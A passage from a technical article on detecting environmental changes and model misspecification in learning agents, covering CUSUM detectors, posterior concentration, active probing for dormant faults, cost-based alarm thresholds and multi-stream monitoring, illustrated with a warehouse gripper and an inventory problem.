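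where n is the number of observations, d(θ) is the KL divergence per observation from the truth to hypothesis θ, and d* is the smallest such divergence on the list. Only the difference d(θ) − d* matters. If every hypothesis became worse by the same amount, the posterior would stay the same. The result also needs some technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the usual ones are not enough.

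Two false hypotheses can be equally close to the truth. For the gripper, this happens at a success rate of about 77.4%. The evidence then favours neither hypothesis in the long run, but its balance can shift far towards either one along the way. After 1,000 grasps, a robot that started with even odds has about an 85% chance of being more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, with either about equally likely. With more data, it can become sure of the other and then switch back. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyzes a similar case.

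The closest hypothesis in KL divergence may not be the most useful one. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* shows that a Bayesian classifier can remain worse than the best classifier it considers, however much data it receives. The posterior can also give the wrong margin of error. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that the posterior still narrows to a normal curve around the best-fitting value, but that this can make conclusions drawn from it less reliable. In the example with bursts of failures, a learner that assumes independence would understate its standard error by a factor of 1.6.

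### Testing a model without an alternative

An agent can test whether all its hypotheses are wrong by checking whether its model could plausibly have produced the record. The statistician George Box argued for such predictive checks in 1980. Gelman and Shalizi recommend the following version.

1. Fit the model to the record y.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many new records of the same length, drawing the unknown quantities from the posterior each time.
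3. Choose a feature T of the record, and find how often a simulated record has a T at least as extreme as the real one.

The damaged gripper fails on exactly every tenth grasp. A learner that considers every constant success rate will grow more confident in 90% as it sees more grasps. The number of failures can't reveal the problem, because the learner fitted the rate to that number. But a record of 1,000 grasps simulated from its model usually contains about ten cases of two failures in a row, and the real record contains none. Fewer than one simulated record in 1,000 would also contain none. The learner now knows that its model is wrong, even though it has no better one.

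Mark Schervish, who wrote a standard textbook on statistical theory, argued that such tests have no place in a Bayesian framework. In his view, someone who is willing to consider other models should add them to the prior. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every model that might be right. They also point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics was in serious trouble before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

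Another option is to add a catch-all hypothesis that stands for "none of the above", but it is hard to decide how probable each possible record should be under it. If all records are equally likely, either outcome of a grasp has a probability of 0.5. The 90% model then scores better than the catch-all on the gripper that fails every tenth time, by 0.37 nats per grasp. After 100 grasps, the odds against the catch-all would have grown by a factor of about 10¹⁶, even though "none of the above" was the correct answer. A more specific catch-all could do better, but only if its designer had some idea of what to look for.

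Some statisticians argue that predictive checks have too little power because they use the same data to fit and test the model. Gelman and Shalizi note that even these critics want a way to reject a model without a specific alternative, and disagree only about the best method. The choice of which feature to check also matters, because passing a check means little if the check would probably have missed the error. An agent that checks its model after every step also needs a test that stays valid however often the agent checks, such as the e-processes that Ramdas and colleagues describe.

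A more basic objection is that every model is false, so enough data will reject any of them. If the gripper's true success rate is 89.9%, a good test will reject 90% after a million or two grasps. Gelman and Shalizi accept this, and say that a check should show how a model fails and whether the failure matters. In a study of US voting, Gelman's team first assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi, so the team let the effect vary. Similarly, a robot can test whether its success rate is at least 88%, if a shortfall of less than two points from 90% would not affect its work.

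### When did the misfit begin?

A model can fail a predictive check because it was always wrong or because the world changed, but the misfit usually starts later after a change. If the gripper has always succeeded 85% of the time, it will have failed more often than the model predicts since the first grasps. If the pad tore at attempt 5,000, the earlier outcomes will fit the model. After a rare event, the outcomes soon fit the model again.

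| Cause | Early record | Recent record | Do the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event | Fits the nominal model | Fits, apart from the event | Yes |
| Model always wrong | Does not fit | Does not fit | Yes |
| Changed world | Fits | Does not fit | No |

The time of the alarm is a poor guide to when the misfit began. If the true rate has always been 85%, the CUSUM built for 60% keeps returning to zero before it raises an alarm. The last return is its estimate of the change point and usually falls shortly before the alarm, so a model that was always wrong looks like a recent change. The robot has to test its early record directly. In the first 1,000 attempts, it would typically find 150 failures where the model predicts 100, more than five standard deviations too many.

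Even a careful comparison of early and recent data can mislead. If the pad tore in transit, after the factory tests, the misfit is present from the first working grasp even though the gripper has changed. Gradual wear has no clear starting date. A greasy batch of 500 parts can look like a lasting change if the record ends before the batch does.

A misfit can also start on a particular date because the agent starts doing something new. Suppose the robot picks light parts for 2,000 attempts and then moves on to heavy ones, which it wrongly expects to grasp just as reliably. Its failures increase at attempt 2,001, though the world has not changed. If the robot goes back to the light parts and still grasps them 90% of the time, its model of heavy parts was probably wrong all along. If it never goes back, it cannot tell from its record whether the pad tore at about the same time.

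## When does an agent's own behaviour hide a change?

An agent's policy determines which states it visits and which actions it tries, and therefore which parts of the world it observes. A change elsewhere can go unnoticed, however large it is. For example, a robot that stops picking light parts also stops collecting evidence about them. A passive observer, such as an engineer who reads the same pressure gauge every minute, does not have this problem, because the readings arrive whatever the engineer does.

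### Detecting a change in the transition kernel

CUSUM needs only a small adjustment to allow for the fact that an agent's successive observations depend on each other. Let T₀ be the nominal transition kernel and T₁ the changed one. When action a in state s leads to state s′, the detector updates its total to

Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + log( T₁(s′ | s, a) / T₀(s′ | s, a) ) ).

The ratio averages 1 in an unchanged environment whatever policy the agent follows, so a threshold of log 10,000 still guarantees an average of at least 10,000 steps before a false alarm.

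Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025) report in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* that this detector is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms if the agent knows both kernels. For kernels that are too complex to write down, they train a neural network on pairs of successive states and use its output in place of the log likelihood ratio. They applied this method to motion-capture recordings to detect when a person switched activities. Their guarantees require the starting point's influence to fade, so that after some fixed number of steps, the process has at least a minimum chance of reaching the same places from every starting point. A robot that might get permanently stuck in either of two rooms would break this condition.

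An agent that monitors only how often each state occurs can miss a change. Suppose a conveyor belt is either running or stopped, and at each step it stays as it is with probability 0.9. If that probability falls to 0.5, the belt still runs half the time in the long run. Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, therefore compare pairs of successive states. For the belt, each pair provides 0.51 nats of evidence on average, which is more than a grasp provides after a drop to 60%. But this comparison can detect only changes that affect states the process visits.

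### The information number of a policy

Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, measure how much a policy reveals by its information number, which is the average evidence per step after the change:

I_π = Σ d(s, a) × D( T₁(· | s, a) ‖ T₀(· | s, a) ), where the sum is over all states s and actions a.

Here d(s, a) is the share of steps after the change in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The information number replaces the KL divergence in the earlier formula, so the delay is about log ARL divided by I_π.

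Suppose the gripper belongs to a warehouse robot that mostly drives and scans shelves, and uses the gripper in only one step out of 50. A torn pad makes no difference to the other 49 steps, so each of them adds log 1, or zero, to the total. The information number is therefore 0.311/50, or about 0.0062 nats per step, and a delay of 30 gripper attempts lasts about 1,500 steps.

This calculation keeps the ARL at 10,000 attempts, which now take 500,000 steps. If the user needs an ARL of only 10,000 steps, the robot can lower its threshold to log 200, because it makes only 200 attempts in that time. The delay then falls to about 17 attempts, or 850 steps, which is still about 28 times the original delay of 30 steps.

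The change can affect how often the agent collects evidence. If the robot retries every failed grasp at once, it needs 1.11 attempts per part on average with an intact pad and 1.67 with a torn one, so evidence of a tear builds up 50% faster per part. If the robot instead avoids whatever has recently gone badly, evidence can stop building up. After three failures in a row, it might switch to a suction cup and stop using the gripper. Its total then stays at 4.16, and it never finds out whether the pad was torn or the failures were bad luck.

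### Earning rewards and gathering evidence

An agent normally follows the policy that earns the most reward under its nominal model. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this policy may have a far lower information number than another available policy. Earlier methods did not account for this conflict. Under them, the agent followed the best policy for the nominal model until a detector gave an alarm, then switched to the best policy for the changed model.

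Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop that orders stock. Each unit costs 1 to order and 5 to hold, and each lost sale costs 100, 200 or 300. At some point, customer demand changes from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 to a uniform distribution with a higher mean. The shop observes demand only through the fall in its stock, so if the stock runs out, it cannot tell how many more units customers wanted. A larger order would reveal more about demand, but the shop would have to pay to hold the unsold units.

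Their solution is a detector with two thresholds.

1. While the detector's statistic is below the lower threshold, the agent follows the policy that earns the most under the nominal model.
2. Between the thresholds, it chooses the action with the largest KL divergence between the two kernels in its current state.
3. Above the upper threshold, it gives the alarm and switches to the best policy for the changed world.

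The table shows average costs over 1,000 simulated runs, with a hazard rate of 1/100. The ideal shop knows exactly when demand changes.

| Maximum stock | Cost of a lost sale | Ideal shop | One threshold | Two thresholds | Information number of the nominal policy | Largest possible information number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 2.56 | 8.45 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 2.56 | 8.45 |
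| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 3.24 | 8.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 1.61 | 1.72 |

The second threshold removed 29% to 43% of the extra cost of not knowing the change point. It helped most with a maximum stock of 20, where the nominal policy's information number was less than 40% of the largest possible. It also cost slightly less than an approximate planner that treated the hidden change as part of the state, and it needed much less computation.

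Banerjee and colleagues tuned all the thresholds to minimize cost. The two-threshold rule becomes the one-threshold rule when its thresholds are equal, so after tuning it could do worse only by chance. The size of its saving therefore matters more than the fact that it saved anything. The shop also knew the distributions of demand before and after the change. An agent that doesn't know what the changed world looks like can't calculate which action would reveal the change soonest. For such an agent, Banerjee and colleagues suggest choosing the action whose worst case over the possible changes is best, but they did not test this.

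### Changes that leave no trace

The lower threshold works only if ordinary behaviour provides some evidence to begin with. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study changes for which it provides none. They call a change dormant under a policy π if

P₀^π(trajectory up to time T) = P₁^π(trajectory up to time T)

for every possible trajectory and every time T before the agent changes its policy. P₀^π and P₁^π are the probabilities of the trajectory in the unchanged and the changed world.

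A change is dormant if the policy never leads the agent to a state and action whose consequences have changed. The probability of a trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses its action and the probability T(s′ | s, a) of the next state. The first factor is the same before and after the change because the policy is the same. The second is the same because T changes only for states and actions that the agent never reaches. The likelihood ratio between the changed and original environments is therefore exactly 1 for every trajectory the agent can produce.

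A detector can use only the agent's record. If that record has the same distribution whether or not the environment has changed, the detector is equally likely to give an alarm in either case. Collecting more data of the same kind cannot help, and neither can a better statistic. A lower threshold would produce more alarms, but they would be no more likely after a change than before it.

Nguyen and Huynh give the example of a weakened motor that delivers only a fraction g of each command. If the current policy always sends this motor zero, the motor delivers g × 0 = 0, just as a healthy one would. Similarly, a torn gripper pad is dormant while the robot only pushes boxes with its gripper closed, but it matters once the robot has to pick something up.

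A dormant change can make an agent miss an opportunity, even though it doesn't affect the agent's current results. Suppose a robot takes a long detour because its model says a corridor is blocked. If someone clears the corridor, the robot sees no difference on the detour and may keep taking it for years. Similarly, a language-model agent that has stopped calling an unreliable tool may not find out that the tool has been fixed.

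### Choosing where to look

An agent can find a dormant change only by probing, which means doing something its current policy would not do. Most of the theory of probing concerns an observer who can check only one or a few of many possible places at a time.

*Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) proves that the most informative action limits how quickly an observer who chooses where to look can detect a change. An observer who knew what the change would be, but not when it would happen, would choose this action every time. Other observers have to find out which action it is. If only one of ten places has changed and the observer picks places at random, nine out of ten observations provide no evidence, and detection takes about ten times as long as it would if the observer always looked at the changed place.

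Their detector keeps a separate CUSUM for each possible change. With a small probability ε, it picks an action at random and uses the result to estimate which change has occurred. Otherwise it picks the action that would be most informative if that estimate were right, and uses the result to decide whether to raise an alarm.

In simulations with 10 locations, an observer who knew what the change would be took about 30 observations on average to detect it, the new detector took 112, and random choice took 306. With 25 locations, these figures were 31, 253 and 764. Random choice therefore took about 10 and 25 times as many observations as the informed observer, as the dilution argument predicts. The new detector was much faster than random choice, but it used most of its observations to find out where to look. With 25 locations, a variant that estimated the change from all its data took 191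 observations instead of 253.

Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, object to how Gopalan and colleagues measured false alarms. Gopalan and colleagues limited the chance of an alarm before a fixed time m. A detector could meet this constraint by always giving an alarm at time m + 1 if it had not yet stopped, without looking at the data, and it would then have no delay for any later change. Lai's requirement, which Gopalan and colleagues cited in support, rules this out because it limits the chance of an alarm in every window of length m.

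Veeravalli and colleagues note that the guaranteed delay of the 2021 detector was more than 160 times the proven lower bound, and that a long period before the change can bias the estimate and slow detection. Gopalan and colleagues had argued that their bound on the delay hardly depends on when the change comes. This is true on average, but Lorden's criterion is based on the worst history before the change, and an unlucky history can leave the estimate far from the truth.

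Under the usual ARL constraint and Lorden's criterion, Veeravalli and colleagues prove that the passive observer's lower bound on detection delay also applies to an agent that chooses its actions, with the KL divergence of the most informative action in the denominator. Their detector reaches this bound as the ARL grows. It estimates the change from a window of recent observations, so data from long before the change can't bias the estimate. It also makes random choices less often as the required ARL grows. Making them with a fixed probability ε would lengthen the delay by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε).

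The estimate becomes expensive to compute when many places could change together. With ten data streams there are 1,023 possible combinations of changed streams, and each additional stream roughly doubles the number. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, avoid this by treating the problem like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. The "payout" from looking at a stream is the log likelihood ratio of the observation. At each step, their detector chooses the stream with the highest value of

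average log likelihood ratio + √( 4v × log L / N ),

where L is the number of steps between restarts, N is how often the detector has looked at the stream since the last restart, and v reflects how much the log likelihood ratios vary. The second term is a bonus for streams that the detector has rarely checked. When one stream starts to produce evidence of a change, its average rises and the detector looks at it more often.

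The detector has to restart these averages regularly. Before a change, every stream has a negative average, and the average closest to zero belongs to the stream whose change would be hardest to detect. Without restarts, the detector would keep observing that stream and rarely check the others. With restarts at suitable intervals, it also reaches the lower bound as the ARL grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the new detector on ten streams. In one test, the means of two streams rose by 0.1 standard deviations and that of a third rose by 1. The third stream provides 0.5 nats per observation, a hundred times as much as either of the two weak streams. At an ARL of 10,000, the first-order formula gives a delay of about 18 observations for a detector that watches only the third stream and about 1,840 for one that watches only a weak stream. The new detector had the shortest delays in the comparison,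 ahead of the 2023 method. An older greedy method did worse than cycling through all ten streams. It stays with one stream until that stream's CUSUM reaches the threshold or returns to zero, so it can spend a long time on a weak stream.

Learning agents often cycle through their actions at intervals to check for changes, and DARLING, a reinforcement-learning method, also relies on forced probes. Huang and colleagues want to use their method in learning agents. They also tried a version that is not given the distributions before or after the change. It detected changes faster than cycling did, but they have not yet proved any guarantee for it.

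Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FAST*, extend this approach to quantities that vary continuously over an area, where an observer can measure only a few points at a time. They find the same kind of lower bound, set by the most informative choice of points. They also warn that a detector may never find a change confined to a small area if it explores too little.

These results require at least one available action to reveal the change. They also assume the observer can look anywhere at any moment, which a robot often cannot do. To test a gripper at the far end of a warehouse, the robot has to drive there first, and the journey may provide no evidence. The relevant limit for such an agent is the largest information number of any policy it could follow, including the travelling, which can be much smaller than the KL divergence of the best single action.

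### Testing idle motors

Nguyen and Huynh tested probes on simulated walking and swimming bodies in which one motor could lose strength while the current task left it idle. The agent had a limited number of probes to find the fault before it learned its next task. Each probe was a short movement aimed at one motor. The agent compared the body's response with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a motor with a known loss of strength. It then computed the score

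S = ⟨r, h⟩ / ‖h‖,

where r is the difference between the actual response and the healthy prediction, and h is the difference between the faulty prediction and the healthy one. The product ⟨r, h⟩ is large when the response deviates in the direction that a fault would cause, so deviations in other directions count for little.

The agent sorted the scores into a few categories and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of a fault in each motor. It then chose the probe it expected to reduce its risk the most per unit of cost. The table shows how often the agent detected a fault, compared with random probes and an adapted version of Gopalan and colleagues' detector. The motor counts are for the standard version of each body.

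| Simulated body | Motors | Random probes | Adapted bandit detector | Nguyen and Huynh's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 99% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 3 | 88% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 8.5% | 19.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 6 | 30.5% | 49.5% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 8 | 8.5% | 6% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 17 | 3.5% | 0% | 16.5% |

With two or three motors, almost any set of probes finds the fault. Detection becomes less likely as the number of motors grows, probably because the agent has fewer probes for each one. The choice of probes matters most for robots with an intermediate number of motors. On the Humanoid, even the new method found only one fault in six, while a simpler Bayesian method found 24%.

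Detection also improved with more probes. In another test, Nguyen and Huynh's method detected 20% of faults when the agent could make only two probes before the deadline, and 48% when it could make four. Random probes detected 9% of faults with two probes and 13% with four.

The new method still had trouble with small faults. On a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated racing car, its advantage in later tasks disappeared when the faulty component kept 70% of its strength, because the response to a probe was then hard to distinguish from noise.

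The detection rates cover only trials with a fault, so they do not measure false alarms. The agent also knew in advance that at most one motor could fail and that the only possible fault was a loss of strength, and it had examples of such faults to calibrate its scores with. A probe designed for weak motors might miss a motor that responds too late.

### What probing costs

Probes take time and energy away from other work, so an agent may have to limit them. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, consider an observer with an accurate but expensive sensor, such as a video camera, and a cheaper, less informative one, such as a motion sensor. The user caps the share of time the observer may use the camera before any change.

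The observer starts with the camera and adds up log likelihood ratios. It switches to the motion sensor when the total falls below zero, and returns to the camera when the total climbs back to zero or after a set number of readings. It therefore uses the camera mainly when the evidence points towards a change. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that this rule can meet any such cap, and that its delay exceeds that of using the camera all the time by at most a constant, however high the required ARL.

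Lubenia and Banerjee's basic method assumes that even the cheap sensor can reveal the change. If a change is dormant, the agent's ordinary work is like a sensor that reveals nothing, so only a schedule can make the agent return to the informative sensor. They also study a version in which the observer sometimes makes no observation at all, which is closer to the case of a dormant change.

Suppose the warehouse robot's current job does not use the gripper, but the robot can pause for one step to make a test grasp. The table compares four rules, all of which use a CUSUM to detect a drop to 60%, with a threshold of 9.21. The delays assume that the pad tears just after a test, when the CUSUM total is zero.

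| When the robot tests the gripper | Share of steps spent on tests before a tear | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | No detection |
| Every 50 steps | 2% | 1,450 |
| Every 50 steps, but at every step while W is above zero | 3.4% | 180 |
| At every step | 100% | 29 |

The third rule cuts the delay by almost 90% for a small increase in testing. The increase is small because a sound gripper fails only one scheduled test in ten, and W then returns to zero after about seven further tests on average. If the pad is torn, a failed test leads straight to an alarm about 80% of the time. Most of the remaining delay is spent waiting for scheduled tests. The extra tests make false alarms more frequent, but the false alarms are still more than two million steps apart on average.

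The delay grows with the number of things that might change. If the robot has 20 mechanisms to check and still makes one scheduled test every 50 steps, it tests each mechanism only once every 1,000 steps. The delay under the third rule then rises from 180 steps to about 3,200.

Probes can also cause the damage they are meant to detect. If a pad has a 1/1000 chance of tearing at each grasp, the tests under the third rule would tear an otherwise idle pad about once every 30,000 steps. A robot that knows when it will next need the gripper could avoid most of this damage by waiting until shortly beforehand to make a few dozen test grasps.

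## Where should the alarm threshold be set when mistakes have costs?

To choose a threshold, the user has to estimate the loss from each kind of mistake and minimize the total. One false alarm every 10,000 attempts is too many if each alarm stops a factory for a day, but needlessly few if someone can check the pad in a minute and a torn pad ruins expensive parts.

### Switching too early or too late

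Suppose the robot has a fast grip that suits an intact pad and a slow, firm grip that suits a torn one. If it switches to the slow grip before the tear, it wastes time, and if it switches long after the tear, it drops parts in the meantime. Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, compare such an agent with an ideal one that sees the change and switches at that moment. The difference in cost is the agent's regret, which is approximately

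C_early × (average steps early) + C_late × (average steps late).

C_early is the extra cost per step of using the new policy in the old world, and C_late is the extra cost per step of using the old policy in the new world.

The approximation assumes that the agent knows both transition kernels and the best policy for each. It also assumes that the world changes only once, with a constant hazard rate ρ, that the agent cannot switch back, and that future costs count almost as much as present ones. The process must also mix fast, meaning that the state at the moment of a switch soon stops affecting later costs.

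Because the agent can't switch back, a false alarm lasts until the change actually comes, which takes 1/ρ steps on average. If ρ is 1/1000 and the penalty is 1 for each early step and 3 for each late step, a false alarm carries an average penalty of 1,000, about the same as 333 late steps.

Dahlin and colleagues prove that the agent minimizes this approximate regret by switching when the probability of a change reaches a threshold. Shiryaev's rule for independent observations has a single threshold, but here the threshold depends on the current state, because the agent is about to get more evidence in some states than in others. A warehouse robot about to grasp a part will learn something about its gripper after one step. A robot about to drive for 49 steps would risk 49 late steps before learning anything about its gripper, so it should switch at a lower probability before the drive than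 before the grasp.

Their equation also implies that the threshold should be at least C_early/(C_early + C_late), which is 25% in this example. Below that probability, the agent expects to lose more from one early step than from one late step, so it should wait. The best threshold is usually higher because switching is final and waiting brings more evidence.

Dahlin and colleagues first tested the rule in random environments with five states and three actions, where the change swapped the effects of the actions. The agent's total cost was within 0.7% of the ideal agent's. At higher hazard rates, false alarms were shorter, so each one added less to the total cost. The thresholds therefore fell, and false alarms became more likely.

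They then used the stock-ordering problem that Banerjee and colleagues had studied, with a hazard rate of 1/100.

| Maximum stock | Cost of a lost sale | Late steps as costly as one false alarm | Ideal shop's cost | Cost with change detection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 19.4 | 17,791 | 17,864 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 200 | 8.1 | 17,832 | 18,302 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 300 | 7.1 | 18,280 | 18,434 | 0.8% |
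| 15 | 100 | 15.5 | 25,941 | 26,131 | 0.7% |
| 15 | 200 | 7.0 | 25,944 | 26,837 | 3.4% |
| 15 | 300 | 5.3 | 26,404 | 26,626 | 0.8% |

These percentages look small partly because each run lasted 1,000 steps and demand changed after about 100 on average, so both shops followed the same policy for most of the run. Dahlin and colleagues compared their rule only with the ideal shop, so the results don't show how much a state-dependent threshold saves over a fixed one.

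### The best threshold for the gripper

In many workplaces, monitoring resumes after a false alarm. Suppose a technician inspects the gripper after every alarm, replaces the pad if it is torn, and restarts the CUSUM. Pads tear every 5,000 attempts on average. Each time the robot stops for an inspection and the pad is intact, it misses 50 successful grasps. A torn pad lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, so each attempt with one loses 0.3 of a successful grasp on average.

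With a threshold of b, the ARL is about e^b and the delay is about b/0.311. The average cost per tear is therefore

50 × 5,000/e^b + 0.3 × b/0.311.

The first term is the cost of false alarms, which falls exponentially as the threshold rises. The second is the cost of delay, which rises in a straight line. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best threshold:

b = log( 50 × 5,000 × 0.311 / 0.3 ) ≈ 12.5.

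The robot then takes about 40 attempts to detect a tear and gives about one false alarm for every 50 tears.

| Threshold | False alarms per tear | Delay in attempts | Total cost per tear, in grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 24 | 146 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 32 | 21 |
| 12.5 | 0.02 | 40 | 13 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 48 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 64 | 19 |

Setting the threshold too high does much less harm than setting it too low by the same amount, so a user who is unsure should err on the high side. Estimates of the harm from each kind of mistake need not be exact. If a false alarm is ten times as harmful as estimated, the best threshold rises by only 2.3, which adds about seven attempts to the delay.

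The formula e^b understates the gripper's true ARL by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this lowers the best threshold to about 10.3 and the delay to about 33 attempts, but the number of false alarms stays the same.

### Harm before the alarm

Suppose the robot handles glass vials of medicine, which raises the cost of each late attempt 100-fold, from 0.3 to 30. The best threshold falls by log 100, or 4.6, to 7.9. The delay falls only from 40 attempts to 25, while false alarms rise from 0.02 to about 1.9 per tear. About two in three alarms are now false, yet the delay still accounts for nearly 90% of the total cost.

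With this threshold, a torn gripper fails about ten grasps on average before the alarm. If the CUSUM total is zero when the pad tears, it takes at least six failures to trigger the alarm. Even a robot that stopped at every failure would drop the first vial. No threshold can prevent harm in the first few steps after a change, because the agent has not yet received the evidence.

Research on negative side effects deals with harm that an agent causes because its model leaves out some consequences of its actions. The robot's nominal model is incomplete in this way just after a tear, since it still puts the chance of a dropped vial at 10% when the true figure is 40%. The usual remedies, such as avoiding actions that are hard to undo or asking a person before taking them, don't require the agent to detect the error first.

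For the gripper, a foam tray under the vials might halve the damage from each late attempt. With the threshold adjusted to suit, the total cost per tear would fall from about 855 to about 460. Lowering the threshold from 12.5 to 7.9 without a tray reduces it by less, from about 1,200 to 855.

### The price of watching many things

Suppose a factory has 1,000 grippers, each with its own CUSUM, and responds to the first alarm from any of them. Each round of attempts brings 1,000 chances of a false alarm, so the ARL falls to about e^b/1,000 rounds. To restore an ARL of 10,000 rounds, the factory has to raise every threshold by log 1,000, from 9.2 to 16.1. The delay in detecting a drop to 60% then grows from about 30 attempts to about 52. Monitoring 1,000 grippers instead of one therefore less than doubles the delay, as long as the factory can observe all of them in every round.

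Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, study an observer who can watch only one stream at a time. They prove that, with M streams, the ARL of their detector is at least 1/M of its ARL with a single stream and the same threshold. The same increase of log M is therefore enough to keep false alarms under control. The detector computes a GLR statistic for each stream and usually watches the stream with the highest one. It chooses a stream at random with probability

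M / (steps since the estimated change point)^(1/3),

or always, if this is greater than 1. The method does not require the user to specify a smallest change, and the share of the delay that comes from random choices shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer. But this can take a very long time. With ten streams, every choice is random for the first 1,000 steps after the estimated change point. With 1,000 streams, this lasts for a billion steps.

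When mistakes have costs, monitoring more streams requires a higher threshold only if most of the streams hardly ever change. If each of the 1,000 grippers tears its pad once every 5,000 attempts, real tears are 1,000 times as frequent as with one gripper, and the best threshold stays at 12.5. If the whole factory has only one tear every 5,000 rounds, the best threshold rises to 19.4.

Changes that affect many streams at once are easier to detect. If the success rates of 1,000 grippers all drop from 90% to 85%, the expected number of failures per round rises from 100 to 150, which is more than five standard deviations. The factory could notice this after one round, but would need hundreds of attempts to detect the same drop in a single gripper. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) shows how the shortest possible delay depends on the fraction of streams that change. Its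 method achieves this delay by transforming each stream's score and summing the results, which combines weak evidence from many streams.

An observer may also want to know which streams have changed. For independent streams, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) bounds the average delay before a detector identifies r changed streams out of K by about

log( K/(αr) ) / I,

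where α is the permitted error level and I is the information per observation. Identifying 100 torn pads among 1,000 therefore adds only log 10, or 2.3, to the evidence required from each, compared with 6.9 for a single torn pad.

### Detecting changes while learning

A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns a policy from rewards, has many things to watch because the environment could change at any state and action. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds change detection to a learning algorithm designed for a fixed environment. The method, also called DARLING, assumes that the environment is piecewise stationary, meaning that it stays the same between abrupt changes. The agent acts in T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, and does not know when or how often changes will occur.

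1. In most episodes, the learning algorithm chooses the actions and learns from the results.
2. At regular intervals, the agent runs a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. Only the detectors use these results.
3. For each combination of state, action and step, the agent keeps a record of the rewards. It also keeps a record for each possible next state, with a 1 if the agent arrived there and a 0 if it did not.
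4. After each new entry, a GLR test splits that record at every possible point and compares the averages before and after the split.
5. If any test detects a change, the agent erases the detectors' records and everything the algorithm has learned, then starts again. It also probes more often after each restart.

The random actions are meant to reveal dormant changes, but monitoring every combination requires many detectors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 400 reward records and 4,000 next-state records to monitor.

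Gerogiannis and colleagues measure regret against an agent that always follows the best policy for the current environment. If there are N changes and rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, they show that the regret is at most the sum of five terms:

| Source of regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| False alarms | T × H × (N + 1) × HSA(S + 1) × δ_F |
| Alarms later than the allowed delay | H × N × (2 + Tδ_D) |
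| Delays within the allowed limit | H × (sum of the allowed delays, in episodes) |
| Probing episodes | H × (αT + 1) |
| Learning again after each change | (N + 1) × R(T/(N + 1)) |

Here δ_F is each detector's chance of a false alarm, δ_D is the chance that a detector with enough data fails to detect a change within the allowed delay, α is the highest probing frequency, and R(n) is the learning algorithm's regret over n episodes in a fixed environment. The factor HSA(S + 1) is the number of detectors. In the first two rows, the proof assumes the agent suffers the maximum possible loss whenever detection goes wrong.

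The agent can make δ_F and δ_D tiny because the amount of data a detector needs grows only logarithmically as they shrink. Most of the remaining regret then comes from delays, probing and relearning. More probing shortens the delays but uses up more episodes. The best probing frequency is roughly proportional to √(N/T). The agent does not know N, so it uses the number of restarts so far instead.

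With a suitable learning algorithm, total regret grows as √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

The upper bound holds only if changes are far enough apart for the detectors to collect enough data. The agent must also have some minimum chance of reaching every state by acting at random. This chance can be extremely small. If reaching a state takes 20 correct choices between left and right, a random agent gets there about once in a million episodes.

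Probing can also be too rare to be useful in shorter runs. In the example with 4,400 detectors, the recommended formula gives about 20 probing episodes in a run of 50,000, unless a restart raises the frequency. The agent would then get only about five results per action, even in a state it visits at the same step of every episode. With the threshold Gerogiannis and colleagues used in their experiments, the GLR test needs at least 14 results to detect a change, even when an outcome goes from never happening to always happening.

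In those experiments, which also lasted 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than its rivals in all ten test environments when changes were abrupt. The average number of changes reached 659, and almost every test violated the assumptions behind the upper bound. But most rivals used different learning algorithms, so the results do not show how much of DARLING's advantage came from detecting changes.

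One of those rivals was MASTER, an earlier method that restarts when rewards fall short of what the learning algorithm guarantees in a fixed environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that, in their simplest tests, MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could detect anything. They also found an error in the proof of its regret bound, and they doubt the error can be easily fixed.

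### Adapting without an alarm

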